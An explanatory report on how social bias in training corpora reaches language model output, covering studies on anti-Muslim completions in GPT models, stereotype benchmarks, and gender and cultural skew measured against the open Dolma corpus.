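# How bias in training data reaches AI-generated text and grows through source selection and repeated use

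## How prejudice in text becomes prejudice in a model

A large language model is a computer program that writes by repeatedly predicting which word is likely to come next. It learns to do this from a training corpus, a very large body of text drawn mostly from the public internet. People wrote most of that text, and many of them hold prejudices about ethnic groups, religions, castes or women, so the corpus contains those prejudices. Some of them reappear in what the model writes. Researchers disagree about how often the model makes them stronger, and about what happens once machine-written text is published on the web, where people read it and later models learn from it.

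### Learning to predict words

During training, the program reads part of a passage and assigns a probability to every word that could come next. It then adjusts its parameters (the millions or billions of numbers inside it) to raise the probability of the word that actually follows. The penalty for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability the program gave that word, and training lowers the average penalty.

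Suppose that nine out of ten sentences in the corpus that begin "The nurse said that" continue with "she", and the tenth with "he". The average penalty is lowest when the model gives "she" a probability of 0.9, so a model that learned its corpus perfectly would reproduce the skew exactly. The training objective accounts for this copying, but any growth in the skew must have another cause.

Resnik (2024) argues in *Large Language Models Are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models* that next-word prediction makes harmful bias inevitable. He gives three true statements about nurses. A nurse is a healthcare worker by definition. A nurse is likely to wear blue at work, which happens to be true and is harmless. A nurse is likely to wear a dress to a formal occasion, which also happens to be true, but using it to guess that a woman at a party is a nurse would be offensive. All three reach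 the model as patterns of words that occur near each other, and next-word prediction does not distinguish between them.

Models also learn indirect associations. Resnik notes that *Les Misérables* and Thermopylae seldom appear together, but a model can connect them because both appear near "outnumbered". A group could acquire an unflattering association the same way, without any sentence in the corpus stating it. Resnik's paper is a position paper with no experiment of its own, and its argument is strongest for models trained only to predict text. Developers add a second stage of training partly to teach the distinction that prediction alone does not.

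### Tuning and looking things up

That second stage is alignment tuning, which makes a model more helpful and less offensive. In its best-known form, the model writes answers, people rate or rank them, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and an algorithm adjusts the first model's parameters to favour answers with high predicted ratings. The algorithm also penalises large departures from the original model, which can otherwise start producing gibberish that scores highly. According to Resnik, adjusting the model too strongly destroys useful knowledge, while adjusting it too weakly leaves old associations in place. The ratings come from a fairly small group of people, who follow a developer's instructions about what counts as harmful.

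Hofmann and colleagues showed in 2024 that much prejudice can survive tuning. When asked directly about African Americans, tuned models produced adjectives such as "intelligent" and "ambitious". But when the researchers gave models the same content in African American English and in Standard American English, with no mention of race, the models more often matched speakers of African American English with low-status jobs. In hypothetical trials, the models also convicted these speakers and sentenced them to death more often. Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji (2026), in *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions*, compare such models to people who sincerely reject a prejudice that still affects their decisions.

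Developers now use more than human ratings to shape a model's behaviour. In January 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published a "constitution", a long description of the values it wants Claude to have, and said that the text directly shapes the model's behaviour. Claude also uses the document to write synthetic data, which is text that a model produces for training, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Updates Claude’s ‘Constitution’ in Response to Rising Ethical Concerns*. The system card (a technical and safety report) that Anthropic issued for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 lists text from the internet and synthetic data from other models among the training material.

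Many assistants now search before they answer, a step that engineers call retrieval. The system turns the user's question into a search query, gets back a ranked list of documents, and copies passages from some of them into the model's input. The model then uses those passages to predict its answer, which depends on which documents ranked high and which of them the model treats as credible. The model can also respond to a document's metadata, such as its author's name, outlet, web address or date.

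### What the output is measured against

Here, bias means a systematic difference in how a system portrays or treats groups of people, or sources linked to them, so a single offensive sentence does not establish it. *AMBEDKAR* (2025) states the same condition formally, requiring that outputs deviate from a reference distribution in a structured way that others can replicate.

A stereotype is a trait that someone attaches to a whole group and applies to its members regardless of evidence. Resnik's mathematical definition of bias is close to this idea. He compares the distribution of answers a system would give before receiving any details of a case with the distribution it gives afterwards, and defines bias as the inverse of the distance between them. If a system answered "nurse" for every woman, whatever job was listed on her badge, the distance would be zero and the bias infinite.

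Representational bias occurs when a group appears far less often, far more often or in narrower roles than a stated benchmark would predict. *A Survey on Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing* (2021), following Kate Crawford, separates such harms of portrayal from harms of allocation, where a system distributes opportunities or resources unfairly. Transmission means that a bias in the training corpus reappears in the model's output, and amplification means that the bias is stronger in the output than in the corpus.

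Stating the benchmark matters because researchers use at least three. They compare output with the training corpus, the real population, or a standard of equal treatment, such as equal numbers of men and women in generated pictures or the same chance of a loan for applicants who differ only in religion.

The share of women among engineers differs considerably between one image generator's training data and the US workforce. *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (Seshadri, Singh and Elazar, 2023) reports that women are 25% of the engineers in the captioned web pictures used to train Stable Diffusion. In US labour statistics for 2023, the figure is 15%, according to *Generating the Modal Worker* (van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues, 2025). A generator that drew women in 20% of its pictures of engineers would therefore show a smaller share of women than the training data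 but a larger share than the workforce.

| Benchmark | Women among engineers | Verdict on an output of 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Training corpus | 25% | 5 points too few: the male skew has grown |
| Real population (US workforce) | 15% | 5 points too many |
| Equal treatment (equal shares) | 50% | 30 points too few |

A developer who moved this output down to 15% would match the workforce exactly and do worse on both other counts.

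Real audits face the same difficulty. *Female Librarians and Male Computer Programmers?* (2019) scored photographs on media platforms against labour statistics, so it counted as an error that the New York Times's pictures of nurses showed a smaller share of women than the workforce has. The study then acknowledged that the newspaper might be aiming for more equal representation. Van der Linden and colleagues asked four models for more than 1.5 million profiles of fictional American workers. Google's Gemini 2.5 made 85% of its software developers women, which exceeds both parity and the 20% share of women among real developers. The same model made 99.9% of its housekeepers Hispanic. The researchers link the figure for developers to tuning for diversity, which is plausible, but they did not test it.

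A model can also be wrong to treat groups alike. The United States military draft applies to men and not to women, so a model that ignores the difference gives a wrong answer. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to distinguish tests based on facts about the world from tests based on values about how it should be. Of the 37 fairness benchmarks for language models it reviews, more than half do not make clear which of the two they test, and 32 rest on the assumption that a fair model treats groups alike. *Beyond Demographic Discrimination* (2026) applies the distinction by giving a model the same scenario with a factual and a value-based framing and measuring how its treatment of matched candidates changes.

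### Measuring amplification

Once the training corpus is the benchmark, the basic measure is a subtraction:

amplification = the group's share in the output − the group's share in the training data

The group in question is the one the data already favour in that role. A positive result means that the skew has grown, zero means that it is unchanged, and a negative result means that it has shrunk. *Fairness and Bias Mitigation in Computer Vision* (Dehdashtian, He and colleagues, 2024) observes that the measure requires no prior view of what fair proportions would be. The drawback is that a model that perfectly copied a severely prejudiced corpus would score zero.

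The measure goes back to *Men Also Like Shopping* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2017). The experiment is dated, since its system labelled photographs and wrote no text, and it used a statistical technique (a conditional random field) that predates today's language models. The researchers trained the system on web photographs, each with a record of the activity and who was doing it. Men were the cooks in 33% of the training pictures of cooking. When the system labelled new pictures of cooking, it identified men as the cooks in 16%. The women's share rose from 67% to 84%, an amplification of 17 points.

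The gap between women and men doubled, from about 34 points to 68. *BRIDGE the Gap* (2026), on the automated scoring of English learners, still defines amplification as the gap in the model's predictions minus the gap in the data. When two shares add up to 100%, the gap between them changes by twice as much as either share, so a reader needs to know which of the two a paper reports.

Across all 212 activities, amplification averaged 5 points, and it reached 7.2 points for activities where one gender already appeared in more than 70% of the training pictures. Zhao and colleagues trace this to such systems' use of correlations when the visual evidence is weak. If two thirds of the cooks in training were women, "woman" is the better guess for a blurred figure at a stove. A system that makes this guess for every blurred figure ends up labelling well over two thirds of cooks as women.

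Later work found two problems with the subtraction. In *Directional Bias Amplification*, Wang and Russakovsky (2021) re-examined the second image collection that Zhao and colleagues had used, where average amplification was 0.040, or 4 points. The system had labelled 75.6% of the people as men, when the true figure was 71.2%. Wang and Russakovsky adjusted the threshold for the label "man" until the overall proportion was correct, and amplification fell to 0.001. Almost all of the effect in that collection had come from the system applying the label "man" too often overall, with little connection to particular objects. They did not repeat the test on the cooking pictures, which belong to the other collection.

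Seshadri and colleagues found that differences between training captions and prompts accounted for about two-thirds of the gender amplification they first measured in Stable Diffusion. Across 62 occupations, the gender imbalance was on average 12.57 points larger in the model's output than in its training pictures. Women made up 25% of engineers in the training pictures, for example, and 10% in the output. The researchers' prompts never mentioned gender, but people who write captions tend to mention it when it is unexpected. Captions stated the gender for 68% of the training pictures of female mechanics, against 30% for male mechanics. Among training pictures of engineers whose captions didn't mention gender, only 10% showed women, the same as in the output. When the researchers restricted the comparison to captions that resembled the prompts and left gender out, average amplification fell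 to 4.35 points.

The same comparison works for text when researchers have the corpus. *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions* (2026) separately measures how much the probability a medical language model gives to a word differs between demographic groups, and how much the word's frequency differs between clinical notes about those groups. Only a divergence between the two differences counts as amplification. Outsiders cannot make this comparison for the leading commercial models because the companies keep their corpora private, so auditors use population statistics instead. Van der Linden and colleagues, for example, report that models exaggerate stereotypes relative to the American workforce, but the corpus may have been just as skewed as the models' output.

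Some theorists define amplification differently. *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification* (Subramonian, Bell and colleagues, 2024) compares the gap in errors between groups when one model trains on everyone's data with the gap when each group has its own model. In the paper's simplified mathematical setting, the shared model can widen the gap even if both groups supply equal amounts of data, so balancing a corpus does not guarantee that the gap won't widen.

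### Where bias can grow

Bias can grow when the model chooses its words. A program that always picked the most likely word would turn the 90% "she" in the nurse example into 100%, and a setting called temperature controls how close a model comes to doing this. Van der Linden and colleagues found that DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral-medium came near this extreme, giving every generated worker in the typical occupation the same gender.

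Bias can also enter through the selection of sources. A model may have a source preference, meaning that it treats a text as credible or cites it because of the outlet or author named on it, when the content is otherwise the same. If a search system or a model passes over sources from some country or community, the answer omits their accounts, even if the model summarizes the remaining sources fairly.

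Bias can grow again when developers retrain on generated text, whether they produced it on purpose or collected it from the web. The increase depends on how much of the new corpus is generated. If text with Zhao's extra 17-point skew made up a tenth of the corpus and the human-written part stayed the same, the corpus would shift by 1.7 points. If it made up half, the shift would be 8.5 points. Heavy reliance on generated text can also make a model's output less varied, which researchers call model collapse.

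Finally, people who work with a biased system may adopt its leanings, then write, hire and rate answers accordingly. Some of that becomes training data, creating a feedback loop in which a system's output becomes part of its later input. Marin-Llobet and colleagues assert that this loop already exists and that bias compounds from one generation of models to the next. Their commentary cites separate experiments for several steps in the loop, but none that follows a single bias through the whole loop.

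The cases cover these places in order, starting with what models write about Muslims, caste and religion, then the sources they rely on, retraining, and the people who use the output.

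## Muslims and violence: an association that outlived attempts to remove it

GPT-3 was one of the largest language models of its time. OpenAI had trained it to predict text and had not yet tuned it on human ratings, so its output gave a fairly direct view of the associations it had learned from its corpus. In *Persistent Anti-Muslim Bias in Large Language Models*, Abid, Farooqi and Zou (2021) had it complete "Two Muslims walked into a" 100 times. The prompt sounds like the start of a joke, but 66% of the completions contained violence, compared with 13–15% for prompts about Christians.

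The researchers counted a completion as violent if it contained any of 26 words, phrases or word fragments, such as "shooting", "bomb", "ax" and "injur", which they chose by reading 100 random completions. Such a list produces false positives. For example, "shot" would match a sample completion in the paper in which two Muslims order "two shots of vodka". But they used the same list for every religion, so it can't easily explain a gap of about 50 points.

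The weapons, places and events varied from one completion to the next, so GPT-3 wasn't repeating a few memorised headlines. Even the prompt "Two Muslims walked into a mosque to worship peacefully" consistently led to violent completions. In a separate test, GPT-3 had to finish the analogy "audacious is to boldness as Muslim is to", and in 23% of runs it answered "terrorist" or a related word. It didn't give any single stereotyped noun that often for the other five religious groups in the test. For "Jewish", it answered "money" in 5% of runs.

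The most reliable remedy Abid and colleagues found was to put a compliment, such as "Muslims are hard-working," before the prompt. Across 50 positive adjectives, violent completions fell from 66% to 46% on average. With the best six they fell to 20%, which was still higher than the figure for Christians, while "calm" made no significant difference. The adjectives seem to have worked mainly by changing the subject. "Luxurious" worked well because it shifted the text towards money and expensive restaurants, although one of its completions still had the two Muslims robbing a bank.

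### Names brought the violence back

OpenAI then retrained GPT-3 on human ratings, partly to reduce toxic output, and called the result InstructGPT. In *Debiased Large Language Models Still Associate Muslims with Uniquely Violent Acts*, Hemmatian and Varshney (2022) repeated the test on InstructGPT with 600 prompts about Muslims, Christians and Hindus. They used a stricter criterion, counting a completion only if the character in the prompt committed a violent crime. Five completions met it, all of them about Muslims, or roughly 2.5% of the Muslim prompts.

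Some of the drop from 66% comes from the tighter count. Among violent completions in the newer data, 27% had someone else as the perpetrator, and in another 16% it was unclear whether the act was a crime. If the same shares applied to GPT-3's violent completions, the tighter count would have reduced 66% to about 38%. That is still about fifteen times the new figure, so tuning had removed most of the violence that the word "Muslim" used to produce.

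Hemmatian and Varshney next replaced the religious label with names made up from first and last names common in each religion. For example, "A Muslim walked into a" became "Ayman Elamin walked into a". In two more experiments, they used the names of celebrities known for something other than violence. The last three columns show how many completions made the character a violent criminal.

| How the prompt identified the character | Prompts | Muslim | Christian | Hindu |
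|---|---|---|---|---|
| By religion | 600 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| By a common name | 480 | 18 | 8 | 4 |
| By a celebrity's name | 480 | 9 | 1 | 4 |

When the prompts used common names, violent completions became about seven times as frequent overall, and the rate for Muslims rose from about 2.5% to 11%. The rise for Christians and Hindus suggests that names also changed the genre of the completions. "A Muslim walked into a" sounds like the start of a joke, whereas a full name followed by "walked into a" could open a crime report. In the completions, characters of all three religions robbed shops or turned themselves in to the police.

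The stereotype shows in the difference between the religions. Muslim names produced 18 violent completions, more than twice as many as Christian names (8) and more than four times as many as Hindu names. Bombs and terrorism appeared only in completions about Muslims. The difference between 18 and 8 would be weak evidence by itself, but the totals across all the experiments (32 for Muslims, 9 for Christians and 8 for Hindus) are much harder to attribute to chance.

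These results separate direct associations, which link the word for a group to a trait, from indirect ones, which reach the trait through something that tends to go with the group, such as a name. Hemmatian and Varshney suggest that OpenAI's retraining concentrated on links between group labels and negative traits, so that a prompt without the label could still elicit those traits. Hofmann and colleagues' later results on African American English, where the prejudice appeared only when the prompt did not mention race, fit the same explanation.

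It is less clear how the name leads to the violence. The model may infer that Ayman Elamin is a Muslim and then draw on a stereotype of Muslims, or such names may occur more often in reports about crime and terrorism. A separate classifier could usually identify the religion from the completion alone. This shows that the model responded to the religious background of the names, but it fits both explanations. The researchers didn't test the names on the original GPT-3, so tuning may have weakened the indirect association considerably without removing it.

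Celebrity names produced fewer violent completions than common names. When the model had information about a person, it sometimes used that instead of the stereotype, as in one completion about a television correspondent visiting a newspaper office. But another completion correctly identified a man as a journalist and then described him carrying a bomb into a hospital in Gaza.

*Muslim-Violence Bias Persists in Debiased GPT Models* (Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney, 2023) repeated the test a year later on a larger scale, using 1,200 prompts with religious labels and 960 with common names. InstructGPT behaved as before. ChatGPT, its successor, gave violent completions to the names at about the same rate, but its bias on the plain word "Muslim" was many times stronger than InstructGPT's, though still weaker than GPT-3's. The direct association had largely returned. Hemmatian and colleagues think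 that further development undid part of the earlier tuning, which is plausible, but they had no access to OpenAI's training process, so they could not check this.

A model that writes violent stories about a group does not necessarily treat its members worse in other tasks. In *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), GPT-3.5-turbo assessed loan applications that carried either religious labels or names. It approved applicants described as Muslim about 6 percentage points more often than Jewish applicants and about 4 points more often than Buddhist ones. It also slightly favoured Muslim names over Christian names. Tuning may have overcorrected, or a loan application may not give the model occasion to write about violence.

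### What 23 newer models write

The models discussed so far are all several generations old. Research on remedies has also relied on older models, and half of the studies in the review *Prompt Engineering Techniques for Mitigating Cultural Bias Against Arabs and Muslims* (2025) tested GPT-3.5. Mohammad and Sheikh (2026) designed *MIRAGE* to repeat the Muslim test on six later models and to add tasks such as screening job applicants and summarizing refugees' claims. They state that the numbers in their draft are placeholders, so there are no real results yet.

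The broadest recent evidence covers stereotypes in general. For *StereoTales* (2026), Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues had 23 models from ten companies write about 650,000 short stories in ten languages. Each prompt specified one fact about the main character, such as religion, age or income level, and one situation, such as going to a job interview. The model had to invent everything else. Native speakers translated the prompts so that machine translation errors would not look like differences between languages.

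Three other models then read each story and recorded the main character's profile on 19 attributes, including education, employment and immigration status. For every pair of traits, the researchers calculated a ratio called lift:

lift = share of the group's characters who have the trait ÷ share of all characters who have it

If 5% of all main characters worked in finance but 15% of the Jewish ones did, the lift would be 3. The researchers kept pairs that had a lift of at least 2 and passed a statistical test, which left 1,580 associations across all models and languages. Many were harmless, such as old people being retired. On a scale from 1 to 5, 247 people in the United Kingdom rated whether each association reinforced a harmful stereotype. The researchers called an association harmful if its median rating was 4 or more.

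All 23 models produced harmful associations, from 20 for MiniMax M2.5 to 45 for Gemini 3 Flash, and each also produced about 200 harmless ones. A quarter of the harmful associations appeared in at least half of the models. Le Jeune and colleagues attribute this overlap to shared training data and similar tuning. Twelve models linked Jewish characters to finance, and all 23 linked non-binary characters to the arts. Larger models did no better than smaller ones. Models that users rated more highly produced a slightly higher number of harmful associations, though the correlation was weak.

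StereoTales compares groups within one model's stories, not the stories with the training corpus, so it can't show amplification. The counts are also a poor measure of how common a trait is, because a trait can be counted whether it rises from 1% of characters to 2% or from 30% to 60%. The attributes describe who a character is, not what happens in the story, so the paper does not show whether newer models still put Muslims in violent plots.

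Models have made progress on simpler tests. Claude Opus 4.6 scores 99.7% on BBQ, a well-known set of multiple-choice questions that checks whether a model falls back on a stereotype when choosing an answer. Such a model can still do badly in StereoTales, partly because a single story about a Jewish banker is not a mistake in the way that a wrong BBQ answer is. The stereotype becomes visible only across hundreds of stories, when too many of the Jewish characters are bankers, so neither a user who reads one story nor a filter that checks outputs one at a time can detect it.

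Forbidding stereotypical depictions tended to reduce the number of harmful associations, but asking for diverse and inclusive characters left it about the same as giving no instruction. When the models rated how harmful their own associations were, their ratings broadly followed human ones, with a correlation of about 0.6. But they rated stereotypes about religion, immigration status and income as less harmful than people did, and stereotypes about gender, where developers have put most of their effort, as more harmful.

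The language of the prompt made a large difference. About half the time, a model produced a given harmful association in no more than two of the ten languages. English prompts tended to produce descriptions of poorly educated Latin American immigrants, and Portuguese prompts produced more harmful associations about Muslims than Spanish ones did. A developer who tests only in English would miss many of these associations. The raters probably missed some too, since they all lived in one country and nine in ten were white.

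### Asking a model to pick a stereotyped group

*Surfacing Subtle Stereotypes* (Saeed, Abdul-Mageed and Shehata, 2025) reports much higher figures. Its benchmark, DebateBias-8K, has 8,400 prompts in seven languages on terrorism, religion, women's rights and economic development. Each prompt instructs the model to write a debate between an expert from a modern region and one from a "stereotyped" region. In a debate on terrorism, for example, the modern expert supports peace efforts and the other argues that such efforts undermine cultural values. Before writing, the model must name a "modern group" and a "stereotyped group" from a list of five: Western, Arabs, South Asians, Indians and Africans.

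The researchers ran every prompt three times on four models from 2024. In English debates about terrorism, GPT-4o chose Arabs as the stereotyped group in 89.3% of cases, Llama 3 in 96.7%, DeepSeek in 99.2% and Claude 3.5 Haiku in 99.5%. In English debates about religion, the range was 94.8% to 99.8%. The paper's summary slightly overstates the results by giving a figure of 95% or more for Arabs in both domains. On terrorism, only 11 of the 28 model-language combinations reached 95%, and the lowest was 78.5%.

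The more serious problem is that the prompt tells the model to name a stereotyped group and gives it no way to answer that no group belongs there. The test therefore measures which group the model picks, not how often it would stereotype anyone in ordinary writing. A model could have learned that people often link Arabs to terrorism, never make the link unprompted, and still choose Arabs every time. Random guessing would pick each group 20% of the time, so the results are good evidence that the models have learned which group the stereotype targets. StereoTales better shows how models behave when nobody asks for a stereotype, although it also requires the model to write about a particular group.

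Saeed and colleagues also report that bias grows sharply in languages with little training text, such as Swahili and Nigerian Pidgin. Some models fit this pattern in debates on economic development. GPT-4o chose Africans as the stereotyped group in 58.4% of the English debates and 77.3% of those in Nigerian Pidgin, and DeepSeek's share rose from 40.4% to 72.2%. But in debates on terrorism, all four models chose Arabs less often in Nigerian Pidgin than in English. Swahili shifted GPT-4o's terrorism debates in Africans' favour, with Africans as the modern group 65.1% of the time, compared with 3.2% in English. The language of the prompt seems to change which group a model treats as local and sympathetic, which a single scale of bias can't capture.

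### Jews, Algerians and Roma

In *From Myth to Model* (*American Psychologist*, 2026), the psychologists Gal Gutman and Michael Gilead used names to look for stereotypes about Jews. They had GPT-4 Turbo invent 252 American names, half of them Jewish, and then guess each person's place of residence, job, three good traits and three bad ones. The model turned each profile into a biography of about 100 words. The researchers removed the names and any mention of religion, then asked language models and 378 people to rate the characters.

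The characters who had started with Jewish names came out as more intelligent, assertive and privileged but less warm and likeable, according to The Times of Israel's *AI models are absorbing antisemitism from humans, study says*. Earlier research on human prejudice had found the same combination of high competence and low warmth. When the researchers asked the models for fictional characters who fitted the profiles, the models matched the Jewish profiles to Walter White and Michael Corleone. They matched the other profiles to Charlie Brown, Bilbo Baggins and Marge Simpson, according to Jeffay's *AI regurgitates antisemitic tropes reflecting human bias, study finds* (2026).

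Human readers noticed the difference without seeing any names, so it must be in the biographies themselves. Part of it probably comes from the jobs. In the samples published with Tel Aviv University's *What's in a Name?* (2026), Zachary Oppenheimer is an ambitious financial analyst and Curtis Stewart "brings history to life with remarkable enthusiasm". Most readers would call an ambitious analyst more privileged, and perhaps colder, whatever his religion. But the choice of job is itself a stereotype, the same one that StereoTales found in 12 of its 23 models.

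Like DebateBias-8K, the method pushes the model towards stereotyping, because it requires the model to guess three faults in someone's character from a name alone. Finally, the researchers said they were studying prejudice and asked three models which social groups people associate with the fictional characters' traits. All three answered Jews, but this adds little evidence of bias, because a model that knows the history of antisemitism well should give that answer.

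Direct associations also persist in consumer products. In August 2026, the French comedian Alicia C'est Tout searched Google in French for "I am alone with an Italian". The AI summary above the results recommended enjoying the Italian charm while listening to one's intuition. When she searched for "I am alone with an Algerian", the second sentence of the summary gave emergency numbers, including the police number.

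The French technology outlet Next extended the experiment to Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude. Saliou (2026), in *Face aux algériens ou aux gitans, Gemini, ChatGPT et Claude*, reports that all three, to varying degrees, favoured the Western nationalities in the test over several African ones. All three presented "gitans", a French word for Roma, as dangerous from the outset.

Journalists ran this test and there is no research paper on it, so it can't support an estimate of how often such answers occur. A woman who writes that she is alone with a man may also be asking for safety advice, but that would apply equally to the Italian and the Algerian. Google's summary draws on the web pages that its search returns, so some of the difference may come from those pages and not from the model. The test resembles the one Abid and colleagues used, changing a single word in an otherwise identical phrase,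 and it still produced a striking result in 2026. Developers may have tuned their models heavily on "Muslim" in English and much less on "Algerian" or "gitan" in French, though nobody has tested that explanation.

### Stereotypes in a model's reasoning

Many newer systems are reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Lee and Lai (2025), in *Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models*, asked whether stereotypes affect those steps even when the answer looks unbiased. They adapted the Implicit Association Test, in which people sort words and pictures as quickly as they can. People tend to sort faster when a pairing fits a stereotype, such as men with careers, than when it contradicts one, such as men with family.

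A language model has no reaction time in this sense, so Lee and Lai counted the tokens (words or pieces of words) in its reasoning. In one condition, for example, they told the model to sort men under "career" and women under "family", then asked where "Steve" belonged. In the other, they reversed the rule. In the paper's illustration, the model uses 64 tokens for Steve under the stereotypical rule and 192 under the reversed one. The researchers ran ten such tests on five models. The tests covered race, gender, age and some non-social topics, but not religion.

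Four of the five models usually reasoned longer when the rule went against the stereotype, with OpenAI's o3-mini using 53% more tokens on average. On race and gender, Claude 3.7 Sonnet instead reasoned longer when the rule followed the stereotype, and it often identified the task as an Implicit Association Test in its reasoning. The two models also refused in opposite cases, evidently because of how they were tuned. Of o3-mini's refusals, 85% came when the rule contradicted the stereotype, while 84% of Claude's came when the rule followed it.

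Longer reasoning does not necessarily mean unfair treatment. Models also reasoned longer when they had to pair flowers with unpleasant words and insects with pleasant ones, although a prejudice in favor of flowers over insects harms no one. The extra tokens may show only that a rule conflicts with how words usually go together, as one would expect from next-word prediction.

Studies disagree on whether reasoning makes the final answers fairer. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that turning on reasoning cut implicit bias by up to 91% in some settings, though the effect varied by model and type of stereotype. Jia, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models*, tested ten models and found no significant reduction. In their experiments, models with stronger implicit associations were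 more likely to make discriminatory choices in medical decision tasks.

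## From an open training corpus to a model's output

Researchers can compare the output of the OLMo models with the text they were trained on, which isn't possible with the leading commercial models. The developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes the models, their training data and many checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in training. OLMo 7B, one of the first, was trained on Dolma, a mostly English corpus of about three trillion tokens. Researchers can count how often Dolma mentions a group and how often particular words appear near those mentions, then compare the counts with the model's output.

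### Occupations in Dolma and in OLMo's output

Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Can Bias Go?*, made this comparison for 220 occupations. For each occupation, they sampled 100,000 Dolma documents and looked for gendered words, such as "she" or "father", in the same sentence as the job title. Only 28 occupations appeared more often with female words than with male ones. "Homemaker" had the highest female share, at 84.8%. For most occupations, women's share in Dolma was lower than their share of the American workforce.

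The researchers then gave OLMo 23 prompts per occupation, such as "On a typical day, the plumber", and collected 50 responses to each under four settings for choosing words. They tested three versions of the model: a base model trained only to predict text, an SFT version trained further on instructions with example answers, and an Instruct version that had also learned from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. This produced over 3 million texts. They counted a text as male or female only if all its gendered words were of that gender.

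The table shows the result of the subtraction introduced earlier, applied to women's share and averaged over occupations, in percentage points. A negative number means the male skew grew.

| Occupations | Base model | SFT | Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | −8.5 | +10.5 | +27.1 |
| Cleaning | +2.7 | +11.2 | +29.3 |
| Construction | −7.3 | +4.9 | +10.0 |
| Installation and repair | −14.1 | −3.4 | +7.1 |
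| Life and social sciences | −5.4 | +31.6 | +51.8 |

The base model reproduced and strengthened the pattern in its corpus. Occupations with few women in Dolma also had few in the output, a correlation that Thaler and colleagues describe as strong for every type of prompt and every setting. Tuning weakened the correlation. The average occupation was 25 points away from equal shares of men and women in Dolma, 35 in the base model's output, 21 in the SFT version's and 25 in the Instruct version's. The final model was therefore as far from parity as the corpus, but mostly in the other direction. Construction and repair work still had the smallest increases in women's share.

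The figure of −8.5 is probably less reliable than it appears. The researchers counted sentences in the corpus but whole texts in the output, and discarding texts with words for both genders can enlarge a majority by itself. Suppose that 70% of gendered words are male and that each text contains two of them, chosen independently. Then 49% of texts have only male words and 9% have only female words, so discarding the mixed texts raises the male share to 84%. Real texts usually describe only one person, so the effect would be smaller, but the researchers did not estimate it. They also did not restrict the corpus to sentences that resemble their prompts, a step that sharply reduced the amplification Seshadri and colleagues measured in image generators.

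Some of the rise after tuning may come from the change in prompts. The base model continued unfinished sentences, while the tuned models followed instructions such as describing a good candidate for a job.

### Tuning that goes further than its data

Thaler and colleagues searched the tuning data for the cause of the rise. The SFT examples were 61% male and 39% female, which is more balanced than Dolma. In the preference data, the average imbalance towards men was 12.8% in the preferred answers and 20.4% in the rejected ones, so a model that learned to avoid the rejected answers would move towards women. This explains the direction of the change, but not how a model trained on mostly male text at every stage came to write mostly about women.

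Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, found a similar puzzle in OLMo 3, a later model. They gave the model an occupation and an education level, asked for a short story about the person, and used a classifier to identify the gender the model had assumed. They did this for 15 occupations, testing the base model and the version after each of three tuning stages. The odds that a character was a woman rose to 2.31 times the base model's odds after the first stage, 2.77 times after the second and 3.14 times after the third. If the base model made half the characters in an occupation women, odds 3.14 times as high would raise that share to about 76%.

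The data for the first tuning stage contain only 7.7% more female words than male ones, and most of the 15 occupations appear mainly with men in those data. Gadhia and colleagues conclude that the surplus of female words is too small to account for the shift. They audited only that stage's data, so the preference pairs may explain some of the later increase. However, the first stage produced the largest jump.

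Tuning increased the number of female characters, but it added less variety to stories about women than to stories about men, a difference that a count of characters would not show. When the prompt stated the character's gender, every tuned version's stories about men were more varied in content than the base model's, by 0.69 to 0.99 standard deviations. For stories about women, the gain was 0.27 standard deviations after the first tuning stage and statistically insignificant after the others.

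The model's output can also contradict its corpus. In the hospital notes used to train ClinicalBERT, a small, older model, "refused" appears about twice as often for Black patients as for white ones (15.4 against 7.8 times per 10,000 words). Yet the model gave the word a lower probability for Black women than for white men. *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions* reports 32 significant associations, 21 of which ran against the notes, and attributes these contradictions to amplification inside the model. But if the direction of each association were random, 16 would contradict the notes on average. ClinicalBERT was also built from BERT, which had already been trained on Wikipedia and a collection of books, so some associations may come from that earlier corpus and can seem to originate in the model if its output is compared only with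 the hospital notes.

### Kimonos, T-shirts and 110 cultures

Gender is easy to count because nearly every document contains gendered words. But many cultures appear so rarely in a corpus that a model may have too little text to learn anything specific about them. Li, Goel and colleagues studied this with OLMo 7B and Dolma in *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora* (2024). They had the model complete sentences about food, such as "My neighbor is Japanese. At dinner, my neighbor probably likes to eat", and about clothing, 300 times per topic for each of 110 cultures. Another model then extracted the foods and garments from the completions.

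Their method, MEMOED, tests whether the model could have learned each pairing from Dolma. Take "miso soup" and Japan. A document counts as evidence if both names appear close enough together for the model to have read them in one passage, and if Japan is mentioned at least as often as all other cultures combined. Documents that mention Japan somewhat less also count when the two names are within two sentences of each other. The researchers then calculated a score for each culture:

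contribution score = documents linking the item to the culture ÷ all documents containing the item

They classified an item as memorised for a culture if that culture's score was more than 2.6 standard deviations above the mean.

For food, 97 of the 110 cultures had at least one memorised item, with an average of about 11. For clothing, only 45 did, and the average was about 2. Cultures that appeared in more Dolma documents had more memorised items, with correlations of 0.67 for food and 0.54 for clothing. Part of that correlation comes from the method itself, since the more documents a culture appears in, the more chances there are to find the evidence MEMOED requires.

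The model's responses were much less specific than these counts suggest. Generic items such as chicken, rice, jeans and T-shirts made up 79% of its responses about food and 91% of those about clothing. Memorised items made up only 4% and 0.8%, though their share was about 42% for Mexican food and zero for food from Trinidad. Almost all the generic garments appeared at least 1,000 times as often in Dolma as the memorised ones, so a model that favours likely words will tend to produce "T-shirt" for nearly everyone.

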